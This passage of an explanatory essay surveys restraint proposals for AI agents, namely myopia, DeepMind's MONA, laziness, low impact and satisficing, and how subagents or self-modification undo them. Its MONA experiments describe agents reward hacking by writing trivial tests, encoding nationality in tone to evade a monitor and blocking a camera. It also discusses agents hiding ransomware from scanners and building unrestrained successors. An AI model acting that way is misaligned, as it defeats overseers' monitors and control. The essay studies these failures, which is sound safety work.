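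These weights describe when a reward arrives but not how the agent gets it. For example, a forecaster that cares only about the accuracy of its current forecast is completely myopic, but it might earn its reward by predicting that a bank will fail, knowing that the forecast itself will cause a disastrous run on the bank.

Hubinger therefore wanted to restrict what the goal is about. An agent with a goal about the state of the world can easily come to care about everything that affects that state. A goal about the agent's own experience might lead it to gather resources so that it could run pleasant simulations of itself. He preferred a goal that concerns only the agent's output, such as "give the best prediction", and ignores the output's effects. But anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs by scoring each output according to its expected effects. Hubinger responded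 by ruling out scores calculated from consequences, which expresses the intention but doesn't yet give anyone a test to run on a neural network.

A more formal proposal, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, aims to rule out deception by changing how the agent models its influence. The agent predicts the consequences of each action as usual, but assumes that the action can't affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones. Deceiving someone is useful mainly because it changes what they do, so the agent expects to gain nothing from it.

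In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* (2021), which is about AI built with roughly existing methods, Hubinger treated LCDT as a proof of concept. He didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because LCDT requires the designer to first specify what counts as an agent. But he strongly doubted that finding a proper notion of myopia would be a fundamental obstacle. The proposals don't yet give engineers a way to check whether a trained system is myopic.

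### Approval in place of foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) focused on what an agent's training rewards rather than how the agent thinks. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. They concentrated on multi-step reward hacking, where no single step is enough. For example, an agent might tamper with a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught.

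The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL trains an agent to maximize the reward for its present action plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to maximize only

I(a) + A(a)

where I(a) is the immediate reward for action a, and A(a) is an overseer's estimate of how much that action improves future prospects. As Filan (2025) summarized it when introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead contributors, the training optimizes each action against a human's sense of whether it is generally good.

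In the earlier example, the first step of plan X earns 1 point immediately, while the first step of plan Y, gathering resources, earns nothing, so a purely myopic agent takes X. An overseer who understands why the resources will be useful could add 2 points of approval to Y's first step, and the agent would then learn to take it. Otherwise, the agent sticks with X. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

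The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results. If approval depended on results, it would credit the earlier action for later rewards, as ordinary RL does.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent that earns money by using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code and the agent loses reward. Under ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, nothing would reinforce the compression, because compressed code doesn't look more useful to the overseer than ordinary code. This protection works even if the overseer hasn't thought of the trick.

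### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In the two settings with language models, each task had two steps and both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary RL carried the reward from the second step back to the first.

In the programming setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model rated whether each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its "solution" returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the agents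 never saw.

The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, the model still learned to cheat under ordinary RL, while under MONA it avoided cheating but learned nothing new.

The second setting used invented loan applications. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, which matched the applicants' finances only 70% of the time. The agent wrote a summary of each application, then decided from the summary alone, and a monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

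The ordinary agent scored higher than that without setting off the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a gloomier tone and then use that tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed about the same, near the limit for an agent that ignores nationality. These results held over five runs of each method.

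In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its tone. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary RL can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused them.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, which earned 1 point. The camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. But if the agent first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could push both boxes into the hole and score twice. Each step deducted 0.01 points, and a run lasted at most 50 steps.

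With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, but with long horizons it cheated by blocking the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, though it could still succeed without cheating over a range of horizons. Making the camera take more steps to block allowed longer horizons without cheating. Outside a toy world, a designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes.

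The paper's released data include a version of this test with neural networks. Heath (2026) analysed that version in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* without repeating the training.

| Training | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than only keeping it from discovering the cheat.

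The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary RL to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders experimented with collusion, for instance by signalling how much they could pay with a first bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but they settled into normal bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up and called the result inconclusive. The three main settings are therefore ones where ordinary RL is known to go wrong. They show that MONA can stop a multi-step cheat, but not how often a system in ordinary use would need it.

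### Where approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that does depend on results. In the loan setting, they had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as approval. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, but it soon went back to cheating by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy picked up the hint.

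Overseers can determine approval in safer or riskier ways. The safest is to ask whether the action would help the overseer finish the job personally, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the job, and their main experiments used this second kind of approval.

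An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders who spotted the hint in a loan summary would bet on a high reward and have no reason to mention that the agent was cheating. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent for it has recreated ordinary RL.

Camera Dropbox had perfect approval because the researchers could calculate the ideal behaviour. Heath replaced this with simple models that learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best run never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath gave it 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As he acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether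 learned approval would be safe in a competent agent.

Even good human approval can rule out good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval perfectly reflects long-run value, and that the agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from each position. Between those cases, MONA gives up good strategies that people can't understand in order to avoid bad ones. Its creators don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing reward hacks is still enough.

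### No guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to control states or rewards beyond the present step. They add that an agent without this incentive could still carry out multi-step reward hacks.

One reason is luck. The first half of a hack may happen to earn a good reward for unrelated reasons, so the agent needs only a short horizon to finish it, as with the head start on plan Y. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because long schemes that look good but aren't should be hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable, though they haven't measured how hard.

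The agent's other training can also cause problems. A language model has already learned a great deal before MONA begins, and if its developers have given it something like a character, that character may lead it to favour hacks that MONA never rewarded.

Lengthening the horizon slightly can also have unpredictable effects. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent foresees a good result at step two, so it takes a path that turns out badly at step three. The researchers had hoped to prove that shorter horizons rule out a definite class of hacks, but examples like this prevented it.

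### Harm inside and beyond the horizon

A short horizon works best against schemes whose reward comes late, such as building up money or influence for years before using it. It does nothing about harm that is rewarded immediately. In the programming setting, an agent could cheat in a single step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA wouldn't prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for people to judge and too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it, which might mean a very small step for a very capable agent.

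Lasting damage is a separate problem. Suppose plan Z earns 2 points per step for five steps and burns down the workshop on the sixth. With a horizon of 5, Z beats X by 10 to 5. After one step, the horizon of Holtman's planner would include the fire, and the planner could change course if the fire was still avoidable. An instance that optimized only for a five-step stage would never change course. Designers would need a separate check for long-range effects, and a penalty for lasting impact would have to cover a longer period than the agent's horizon.

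Myopia also doesn't make an agent gentle before its deadline. The broom with a one o'clock deadline still floods the workshop, and it may work more recklessly than a far-sighted broom. If nothing after one o'clock counts, it has no reason to save fuel, spare its own machinery or leave water in the well. It could also build a far-sighted helper if that was useful before one o'clock.

With MONA, long-range aims can still enter through the overseer. The agent has an incentive to make its present action look good, and if the overseer lets it explain its plans, it may learn to write persuasive explanations instead of true ones. Even an honest agent with a well-informed overseer can serve a long-term plan. If the overseer wants to control the world's aluminium supply in thirty years, she can approve each purchase as it comes up, and an agent that never looks past the next purchase will carry out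 the whole plan.

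## One task compared: why no property guarantees another

A lazy agent, a low-impact agent, a satisficer and a myopic agent can each do something different when given the same job. The following example and its numbers are invented. Mickey wants his cauldron full at the end of the day, and the broom has six plans to choose from.

| Plan | Effort | Impact | Chance full after one hour | Chance full at day's end |
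|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry buckets | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Open a dam by pulling one lever | 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Carry buckets, then undo every other trace | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Make self-copying brooms | 50 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| Seize every pump in town | 200 | 300 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One unit of effort is roughly the work of pulling a lever, and one unit of impact is roughly a wet patch on the workshop floor.

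Mickey intends the broom to carry buckets. This plan's chance of success rises during the day because the broom has time to top up the cauldron. Opening the dam fills the cauldron but also floods much of the valley. In the third plan, the broom carries the same buckets, then dries every splash and polishes out every scratch it left on the stairs. In the fourth, self-copying brooms spend most of the first hour making more brooms, but by evening there are thousands of them keeping the cauldron topped up. In the fifth, the broom takes the town's pumps and fills the cauldron within minutes, but the owners then come to take them back, and the cauldron often tips over in the scuffle.

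A maximizer that counts only the day's end makes the self-copying brooms, because no other plan reaches 0.9999. Suppose Mickey requires a chance of at least 0.95 at day's end. That rules out the pumps and doing nothing, which leaves four plans. The least-effort agent opens the dam, and the least-impact agent picks the plan that undoes every trace. A satisficer may take any of the four. A myopic agent that maximizes its score for the first hour seizes the pumps, because Mickey's requirement applies only to the evening.

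Only the satisficer might carry the buckets, and it could also choose another adequate plan. Carrying buckets has the second-lowest effort and the second-lowest impact of the four adequate plans, so an agent that minimizes only one of these chooses a different plan.

Soares's talks treat such limits as separate conditions. In his Google talk, published by MIRI, his example of a limited goal is to fill the cauldron without being too clever, working too hard or causing harm he hadn't anticipated. A ban on working too hard excludes the third plan but not the dam, and a ban on harm does the reverse. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, he also contrasts the broom's score with a "Task", a goal with bounds on space, time, effort and "fulfillability", meaning roughly that the agent can finish it. These correspond loosely to impact, horizon, effort and threshold. But bounds on the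 goal alone aren't enough, since the maximizer still fills the town with brooms even though Mickey's job involves one cauldron and one day.

### Twelve pairs

One property guarantees another only if every agent with the first also has the second, so a single exception disproves the guarantee. Four properties give twelve ordered pairs to check. Here, a lazy agent prefers less effort and a low-impact agent prefers less change. An agent meets the threshold if its plan has at least a 0.95 chance of success at day's end. It is myopic if nothing after the first hour affects its choice.

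| The agent has | but isn't lazy | but isn't low-impact | but misses the threshold | but isn't myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laziness | – | opens the dam | does nothing | builds a pump to save work later |
| Low impact | undoes every trace | – | does nothing | dries a splash that would rot the floor by spring |
| Satisficing | undoes every trace | makes brooms | – | makes brooms |
| Myopia | seizes the pumps | seizes the pumps | seizes the pumps | – |

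Opening the dam takes a tenth of the effort of carrying buckets but has a hundred times the impact. Carrying buckets also has ten times the impact of undoing every trace, which takes a hundred times as much effort. Laziness and low impact can still be useful restraints. The lazy agent does only a tenth as much damage by opening the dam as the maximizer does with its brooms, and we can't tell from an invented example how often a lazy agent would find such an easy but damaging option.

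Without a threshold, the lazy agent and the low-impact agent would both do nothing, since doing nothing takes the least effort and changes the least. The least-effort rule avoids this only because it considers just the plans that do the job, which is itself a threshold. A penalty on effort can replace the threshold, but only if the penalty is low enough. At 1 point per unit of effort, the dam scores 0.97 − 1 = −0.03 and every other active plan scores lower, so the broom doesn't move. Too high a penalty on impact has the same effect, as Armstrong and Levinstein recognized.

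Seizing the pumps shows that myopia doesn't guarantee laziness, low impact or satisficing. It takes twenty times the effort of carrying buckets, has three hundred times the impact, and leaves the cauldron full at day's end only 60% of the time. The myopic agent still chooses it because it maximizes the first-hour chance of a full cauldron, which is 0.999 for the pumps and 0.95 for the dam.

Yudkowsky's list of principles for a limited AI, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, suggests that one component should look for short-term solutions while a separate one checks whether a one-day solution has effects over the next year. The checker answers only yes or no, and the AI doesn't use its answers to shape the solutions. The separate check would be unnecessary if myopia guaranteed low impact. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)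 warns that a naive version of myopic training might produce agents that can't plan for the long term. Such an agent would miss the threshold on any job that needs early preparation.

A satisficer can take any of the four adequate plans, so it might make the brooms or spend 1,000 units of effort on drying and polishing. Arbital describes a similar danger, in which an agent that isn't trying very hard finds an easy solution that still turns the galaxies into pink cars. The coding agents tested by Chen and colleagues also completed most tasks but often did damage along the way.

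If the satisficer picked at random, its average impact would be about 275, and half the time it would choose the dam or the brooms. Adding other drastic plans to the list would make it choose a drastic plan more often. A stronger form of the theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* captures this effect. If one set of outcomes contains n separate copies of a smaller set, the rearrangements of values that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller one by at least n to 1.

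The brooms also show that a satisficer needn't be myopic. They have only a 0.50 chance of success in the first hour, lower than any other plan except doing nothing, but the satisficer can accept them because its threshold applies to the evening. If Mickey applied the 0.95 threshold to the first hour instead, only the dam and the pumps would pass, and the satisficer would be myopic too. He has to decide both how good the result must be and when to judge it. According to *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, the flood is entirely the fault of someone who doesn't specify how long the cauldron must stay full, or that 99.9% is as good as 99.99%.

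### Saving work and preventing rot

Comparing the remaining two pairs requires a task that lasts longer than one day. Suppose Mickey wants the cauldron full every day for a year. Pulling the lever takes 1 unit of effort a day, or 365 in total. Building a pump takes 60 units, after which the pump runs by itself. A lazy agent that counts its effort over the whole year builds the pump and saves 305 units.

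On the first day, the pump takes sixty times as much effort as the lever. It doesn't save effort overall until day 61, so an agent that looked only a month ahead would keep pulling the lever. The lazy agent might also use some of the 305 units it saved to guard the pump, if that took less effort than going back to the lever. Its dislike of work would then lead it to work now to save effort later and to protect what it had built, both of which myopia should prevent. A lazy agent that counted only today's effort would behave myopically, but laziness alone doesn't determine how far ahead an agent counts effort.

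Low impact can require an agent to look far ahead. Suppose a splash on the floor does no harm today but will rot a board by spring. An agent can't deliberately avoid that damage unless it looks that far ahead. The low-impact agent dries the floor, while an agent with a one-hour horizon leaves it wet. The AI that takes control of the weather so that its later actions can't disturb the weather is using the same foresight in a more extreme way.

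### Assumptions that would link the properties

One property would secure another if the agent's options were limited in the right way. For example:

- A limit on effort would also limit impact if each unit of effort could change the world only so much.
- A limit on impact would also limit effort if all work left traces that the agent couldn't undo.
- A myopic agent would meet the threshold if its best first-hour plan had at least a 0.95 chance of filling the cauldron and a full cauldron always stayed full.
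- A myopic agent would have low impact if every large change needed more than an hour of preparation, brought no reward in the meantime, and had not already been started by someone else.
- A lazy agent would act like a myopic one if work done today never saved work later. The least work for the year would then be the sum of the least work for each day.
- A satisficer would have low impact if every adequate plan did. Quantilizers, which draw from a trusted set of plans, are an attempt to make this nearly true.

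The link from effort to impact is the easiest to quantify. If impact never exceeds k units per unit of effort, capping effort at E units limits impact to kE units.

Suppose the broom can only carry buckets. Its impact is 0.1 per unit of effort, so k is 0.1, and a cap of 10 units limits the impact to 1, a single wet patch. The dam has an impact of 100 per unit of effort. Once the broom learns about the lever, k rises a thousandfold, and the same cap limits the impact only to 1,000. To bring the limit back to 1, Mickey would have to cap effort at 0.01 units, which is too little for the broom to pull the lever or carry buckets.

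The plan that undoes every trace similarly weakens the link from impact to effort, since it takes 10,000 units of effort for each unit of impact. A designer could restore the link by counting all the energy the broom used as impact, because no amount of polishing would undo that energy use. But this would amount to adding a limit on effort.

### Why the links loosen as ability grows

The number k is the highest ratio of impact to effort among all the plans the agent can find and carry out, so learning a new plan can raise k but can't lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that a smarter and better-resourced agent gets more done with the same effort, so greater ability can also raise the ratio for plans the agent already has.

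When the list of plans is short, the properties may all lead to the same choice. Suppose the broom knows only how to carry buckets and how to do nothing. A maximizer carries buckets, and so do the least-effort agent, the least-impact agent and the satisficer (all with the 0.95 requirement), and the agent that maximizes its first-hour score. Somebody testing these five brooms couldn't tell from their behaviour which restraint each one had, or whether it had any.

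MIRI's *AI Alignment*, based on a talk at Stanford, makes a similar point about goals. If a robot could only leave the cauldron full or empty, a score of 1 for full and 0 for empty would favour the right result, even though it leaves out floods and deaths. The score fails once the robot has more options, such as pouring in bucket after bucket.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from rooms full of traps. An early learning program called DQN wasn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room, and it would have stayed there however much its designers rewarded items elsewhere. A program that could reach the next few rooms would leave if a sword there was worth more than the key in the first room. DQN had a small effect on the game because it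 lacked skill, and a designer who mistook this for restraint would be surprised when a more capable program left the room.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that the same was true of power-seeking in 2022. They think trained agents didn't resist being switched off then because they couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions, even though resisting would often have served their goals. The theorem supports the claim about goals. They label as speculation the further claim that better training will produce agents that act on such goals.

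Greater knowledge can weaken a restraint even if the agent has no new plans. For example, an impact penalty could become weaker once the agent learns how the weather works. The Stanford talk published by MIRI gives another example, which is that moving one hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared through gravity. Once the agent knows this, a penalty that counts the things it disturbs is the same for every plan.

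But the links can also fail for a weak agent. The Google talk published by MIRI describes an experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell had a simple program evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and replayed a signal from the test device, leaving the capacitor on the chip unused. The result astonished the researchers. A designer who estimates k from the plans that come to mind may therefore set it too low even for a simple agent.

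Designers can sometimes hold k down by taking options away. If Mickey locks the room with the dam's lever, the broom loses the plan with the highest ratio of impact to effort. But he would have to block other plans too, because the self-copying brooms have an impact of 20 per unit of effort, 200 times the ratio for carrying buckets. An effort cap would then protect against large changes only while all these barriers held, and a more capable broom might get past one.

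### Which failures each property prevents

The table at the end of this section shows how each of the four properties affects seven failures. Each entry assumes that the property works as designed and that the agent would otherwise be prone to the failure. "Worse" means the property would make the failure more likely.

Most of the entries rest on argument or on tests in small environments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses satisficers, quantilizers and short planning horizons as different ways to limit optimization. In 2025 it noted that most of the approaches it discussed had not been tested in frontier AI systems, with the notable exception of myopic training guided by an overseer's approval.

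Several entries say "partly" because the protection depends on details:

- Satisficing allows an agent to stop working but doesn't make it stop. Low impact prevents extra work only if that work changes something.
- Laziness discourages gathering resources only when this takes more effort than it saves. Low impact discourages it only if the measure counts gains in power.
- Low impact prevents delayed damage only if it covers a long enough period. A threshold for the day's end rules out the pumps, but it would allow a plan that kept the cauldron full and rotted the floor.
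- Myopic training can prevent fakes that need several steps, but not those that need only one.

Myopia prevents an agent from gathering resources only when the reward for doing so comes after its horizon. The entry for laziness and faked results applies to a true effort-minimizer. Sun and colleagues found that one current model copied fewer answers at low effort, but its effort setting doesn't work like the least-effort rule.

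| Failure | Laziness | Low impact | Satisficing | Myopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless work for tiny gains in certainty | prevents | partly | partly | no effect |
| An easy plan with large side effects | worse | prevents | no effect | no effect |
| Endless work to erase side effects | prevents | worse | partly | no effect |
| Leaving the job undone | worse | worse | prevents | worse |
| Gathering resources for later use | partly | partly | no effect | prevents |
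| Success now and damage later | no effect | partly | partly | worse |
| Faking the result | worse | no effect | no effect | partly |

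## When the agent can build or become another agent

An agent that keeps perfectly to its own restraint can still build another agent that has none. If it can edit its own program, it can also remove the restraint from itself. Anything an agent builds or turns itself into is its successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that there is no deep difference between building a successor and becoming one, because an agent that plans ahead has to treat its own future self as one more part of the world.

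A property of an agent is reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of a successor that has it, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve only of successors that have it. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips. Its goal is stable, because a successor that valued staples would make fewer paperclips. An agent whose restraint is consistent but not stable may keep it for years, then drop it as soon as an unrestrained design is equally convenient.

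Some theoretical work addresses which features last. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a "realistic" agent, which predicts how a change to itself would alter its later behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. If it starts out acting optimally, it will only modify itself in ways that keep it doing so. An "ignorant" agent, which doesn't realize that changing itself will change what it does, is indifferent to such changes and might damage its own circuits. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), even a realistic agent isn't absolutely guaranteed to keep its goal, and in some simulations it failed to.

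So a restraint is more likely to last if it is part of the agent's goal, because the agent uses its goal to judge successors. A restraint in the rule for choosing plans isn't protected this way. The wording of the goal also matters, since a flood caused by any broom violates "keep the valley dry", while "don't work hard" applies only to the broom that has that goal.

### The hard-working servant

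If the broom has to keep the cauldron full for a year, pulling the lever takes 365 units of effort, building a pump takes 60, and making a second broom that isn't lazy might take only 40. The least-effort broom then makes the second broom, because it minimizes only its own effort. The second broom might haul water day and night, or dam a river to be sure of the supply, and none of that work would add to the first broom's 40 units.

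In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees a reasonable chance to create a harder-working servant to do all their work forever. That person has a reason to build the servant. Someone who merely stops once the job is done lacks that reason, but has no reason to avoid building the servant either, and may find it about as easy as doing the job.

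A cap on effort has the same gap. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong considers an AI that must achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles. It could use those cycles to create another agent to carry out its task (he calls this a subagent) and leave the limit out of the subagent's program. He expected limits on energy to fail in the same way.

If Anyone Builds It adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if there were a lazy enough way to do it. That seems right for an AI that just stops when the job is done, but doubtful for one that strictly minimizes its effort. If the broom rewrites itself to be hard-working, the work it does afterwards still counts as its own effort, so a strict effort-minimizer would build the servant but wouldn't rewrite itself.

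The argument also works only if making the servant is easier than doing the job. That surely isn't true of filling one cauldron, but it might be true of curing cancer. Current AI systems could copy themselves easily, but an exact copy of a lazy model is just as lazy. The model would probably have to train a hard-working one, and would then have the same trouble controlling it that its own developers had. This obstacle may shrink. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that a world that has built an AI will have plenty of tools for building more.

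### Satisficers on a game show

Armstrong's 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a threshold gives no protection once an agent can rewrite itself. His argument has three steps:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Having a maximizer at work is therefore worth at least as much, in expected score, as having a satisficer.
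2. If a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by turning into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that.
3. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way.

He allows an exception when other agents punish an agent for being a maximizer. Otherwise, he concludes, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very well-written rules forbid all moves of this kind.

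The first two steps show only that a satisficer may become a maximizer. The third relies on the plan being easy, but a satisficer doesn't prefer easy plans unless somebody gives it that preference. Armstrong needed a case where staying a satisficer isn't good enough to justify the word "want" in the title, and a commenter supplied one.

Sally is a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips. She goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected total as a satisficer is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and get 10, so its expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss because that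 is the only way she can reach her target.

Choosing at random between the 9 and the 10 would bring Sally's expected total only to 8.75, short of her target. But she could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximizer here. A commenter replied that it does so only when nothing less will reach the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she was. The example depends on her target being the highest expected total anyone could get from the game, so a designer who sets an easy target will meet this problem less often.

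The game show case also explains a disagreement about whether satisficing is reflectively consistent. Arbital's *Other-izing* calls it consistent but not stable, because a satisficer can approve of either a satisficer or a maximizer as its successor. Armstrong later argued in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) that it isn't even consistent, because a satisficer sometimes prefers to change. Each is right about a different situation. A satisficer approves of its present form when it expects that form to reach the target. Sally doesn't expect this on the game show, so she prefers to change.

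Another commenter objected that Armstrong had given his satisficer a maximizer's goal and then added the threshold as a separate constraint, like a man who loves money and obeys the law but can switch the law off. The commenter thought the threshold should be part of the goal. The table applies several such goals to Sally's game.

| Sally's goal | If she stays as she is | If she becomes a paperclip maximizer | Result |
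|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 expected | 8.5, fails | 9, passes | she changes |
| As many as possible, counting none beyond 9 | worth 8.5 | worth 8.5 | indifferent |
| Between 8 and 11 expected | 8.5, passes | 9, passes | either |
| Between 8 and 8.75 expected | 8.5, passes | 9, fails | she stays |

If the score is capped, the tenth paperclip adds nothing to it, so Sally gains nothing by changing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, and the two agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. Indifference isn't much protection anyway, since an indifferent agent may change for any trivial reason.

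The commenter suggested the range from 8 to 11. This range gives an agent a reason not to become a maximizer whenever a maximizer would push the expected number above 11. On the game show, nobody can push it that high, so only a narrower range keeps Sally from becoming one.

In his 2017 post, Armstrong studied one such agent, a "doubly bounded satisficer" that tries to keep its expected score between two limits. In his example, the agent will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its score is whichever it picks. Picking blindly gives an expected score of 1/2, and always picking the higher gives 2/3. If the limits are just either side of 1/2, the agent can't become a maximizer, because 2/3 is too high. Maximizing is the only way to stay within the limits if they are just either side of 2/3. Armstrong describes the design as odd and not directly useful, and claims only that the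 agent doesn't immediately want to become a maximizer.

The limits must also apply to the expected number of paperclips. If Sally instead earned a point for actually having exactly 9 paperclips, and maximized her chance of earning it, she would again keep counting them forever.

### Two agents, each with no impact

Low impact seems to handle this case better than laziness or satisficing. An impact penalty is usually part of the goal, and it measures changes to the world no matter who makes them. If a servant would flood the valley, making the servant has a high impact, so the broom has a reason not to.

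The gap is in the baseline, and Armstrong found it by imagining two AIs with the same task. Suppose Mickey has two low-impact brooms, and each will open the dam if the other doesn't. He subtracts 0.01 points from a broom's score per unit of impact. A single broom would lose one point for the dam's 100 units, more than it could earn by filling the cauldron, so it would carry buckets. But each of the pair compares opening the dam with doing nothing. If it did nothing, the other would open the dam, so each counts its own impact as zero and the valley floods.

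This depends on what the brooms expect of each other. If each expects the other to carry buckets, opening the dam would count as a large change. But if each already expects the flood, a symmetric distance would penalize a broom for preventing it.

A single agent could also create this problem. During its first task, it builds a backup, which appears harmless because the two together do only what the agent would have done alone. By the second task, the backup is part of the baseline, and both can count themselves as harmless. A designer could make the agent consider how building a backup will affect its impact on later tasks, but then it would also have a reason to control the weather in advance or influence its programmers to give it less disruptive tasks.

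Attainable utility has a related weakness, because it measures what the agent itself could achieve. The penalty would apply if the agent built a servant that obeyed every order, since this would greatly increase the agent's abilities. But a servant that worked only on the main task and ignored all other orders might leave the agent's own abilities much the same, however powerful the servant became. Armstrong's later series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*, examines how subagents can get around such measures.

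Even so, his 2015 post treats reduced impact as a partial answer to subagents. Reduced impact doesn't stop an AI from making subagents, or make it switch them off afterwards, but it should keep them from having much influence. He thought the most promising version was one in which the AI must leave no detectable sign that it ever existed, because a leftover subagent would be a sign. But if the definition of influence had a loophole, any remaining subagents could exploit it.

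### A far-sighted helper for a short-sighted agent

A myopic agent builds a helper only if doing so earns more within its horizon than working alone. Suppose the agent looks five steps ahead and can earn 1 point per step by working alone. If a helper takes two steps to build and then earns 3 points per step, the agent builds it, because it can expect 9 points from building and only 5 from working alone. If the helper takes four steps to build, the agent can expect only 3 points from it and keeps working alone. A short horizon therefore rules out quite a lot of successors, because they would take too long to build.

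How far the helper looks ahead can affect this calculation only indirectly. A very patient helper might spend its first five steps gathering resources and earn nothing, so the myopic agent would reject it. The dangerous kind of helper earns its 3 points per step from the start while also preparing for next year. The myopic agent doesn't object to those preparations, and its own short horizon doesn't limit the helper afterwards.

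A planner whose horizon keeps moving forward isn't reflectively consistent. At step 1 it counts only the points from steps 1 to 5. At step 5 it will count those from steps 5 to 9, so it might then give up a point to gain several at step 6. By its step 1 criteria, that trade is a pure loss, because points at step 6 don't count. If it could choose its successor at step 1, it would prefer one that never looked past step 5, and it wouldn't care what that successor did from step 6 onwards.

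An agent with a short horizon could still have reason to build a helper that brings it reward within that horizon. Training with an overseer's approval, as in MONA, could discourage this. The overseer would have to recognize what the agent was building, which may be hard if the helper looks like ordinary software.

### Counting a successor's work as one's own

The obvious remedy is to count whatever the agent's successors do as the agent's own doing. If the hard-working servant would put in 3,000 units of effort over the year, making it counts as 3,040 units for the lazy broom instead of 40, so the broom builds the pump. The designer could likewise measure impact against a world in which the agent had never built anything. This would include the effects of a backup that the agent made itself, but not of one that somebody else supplied.

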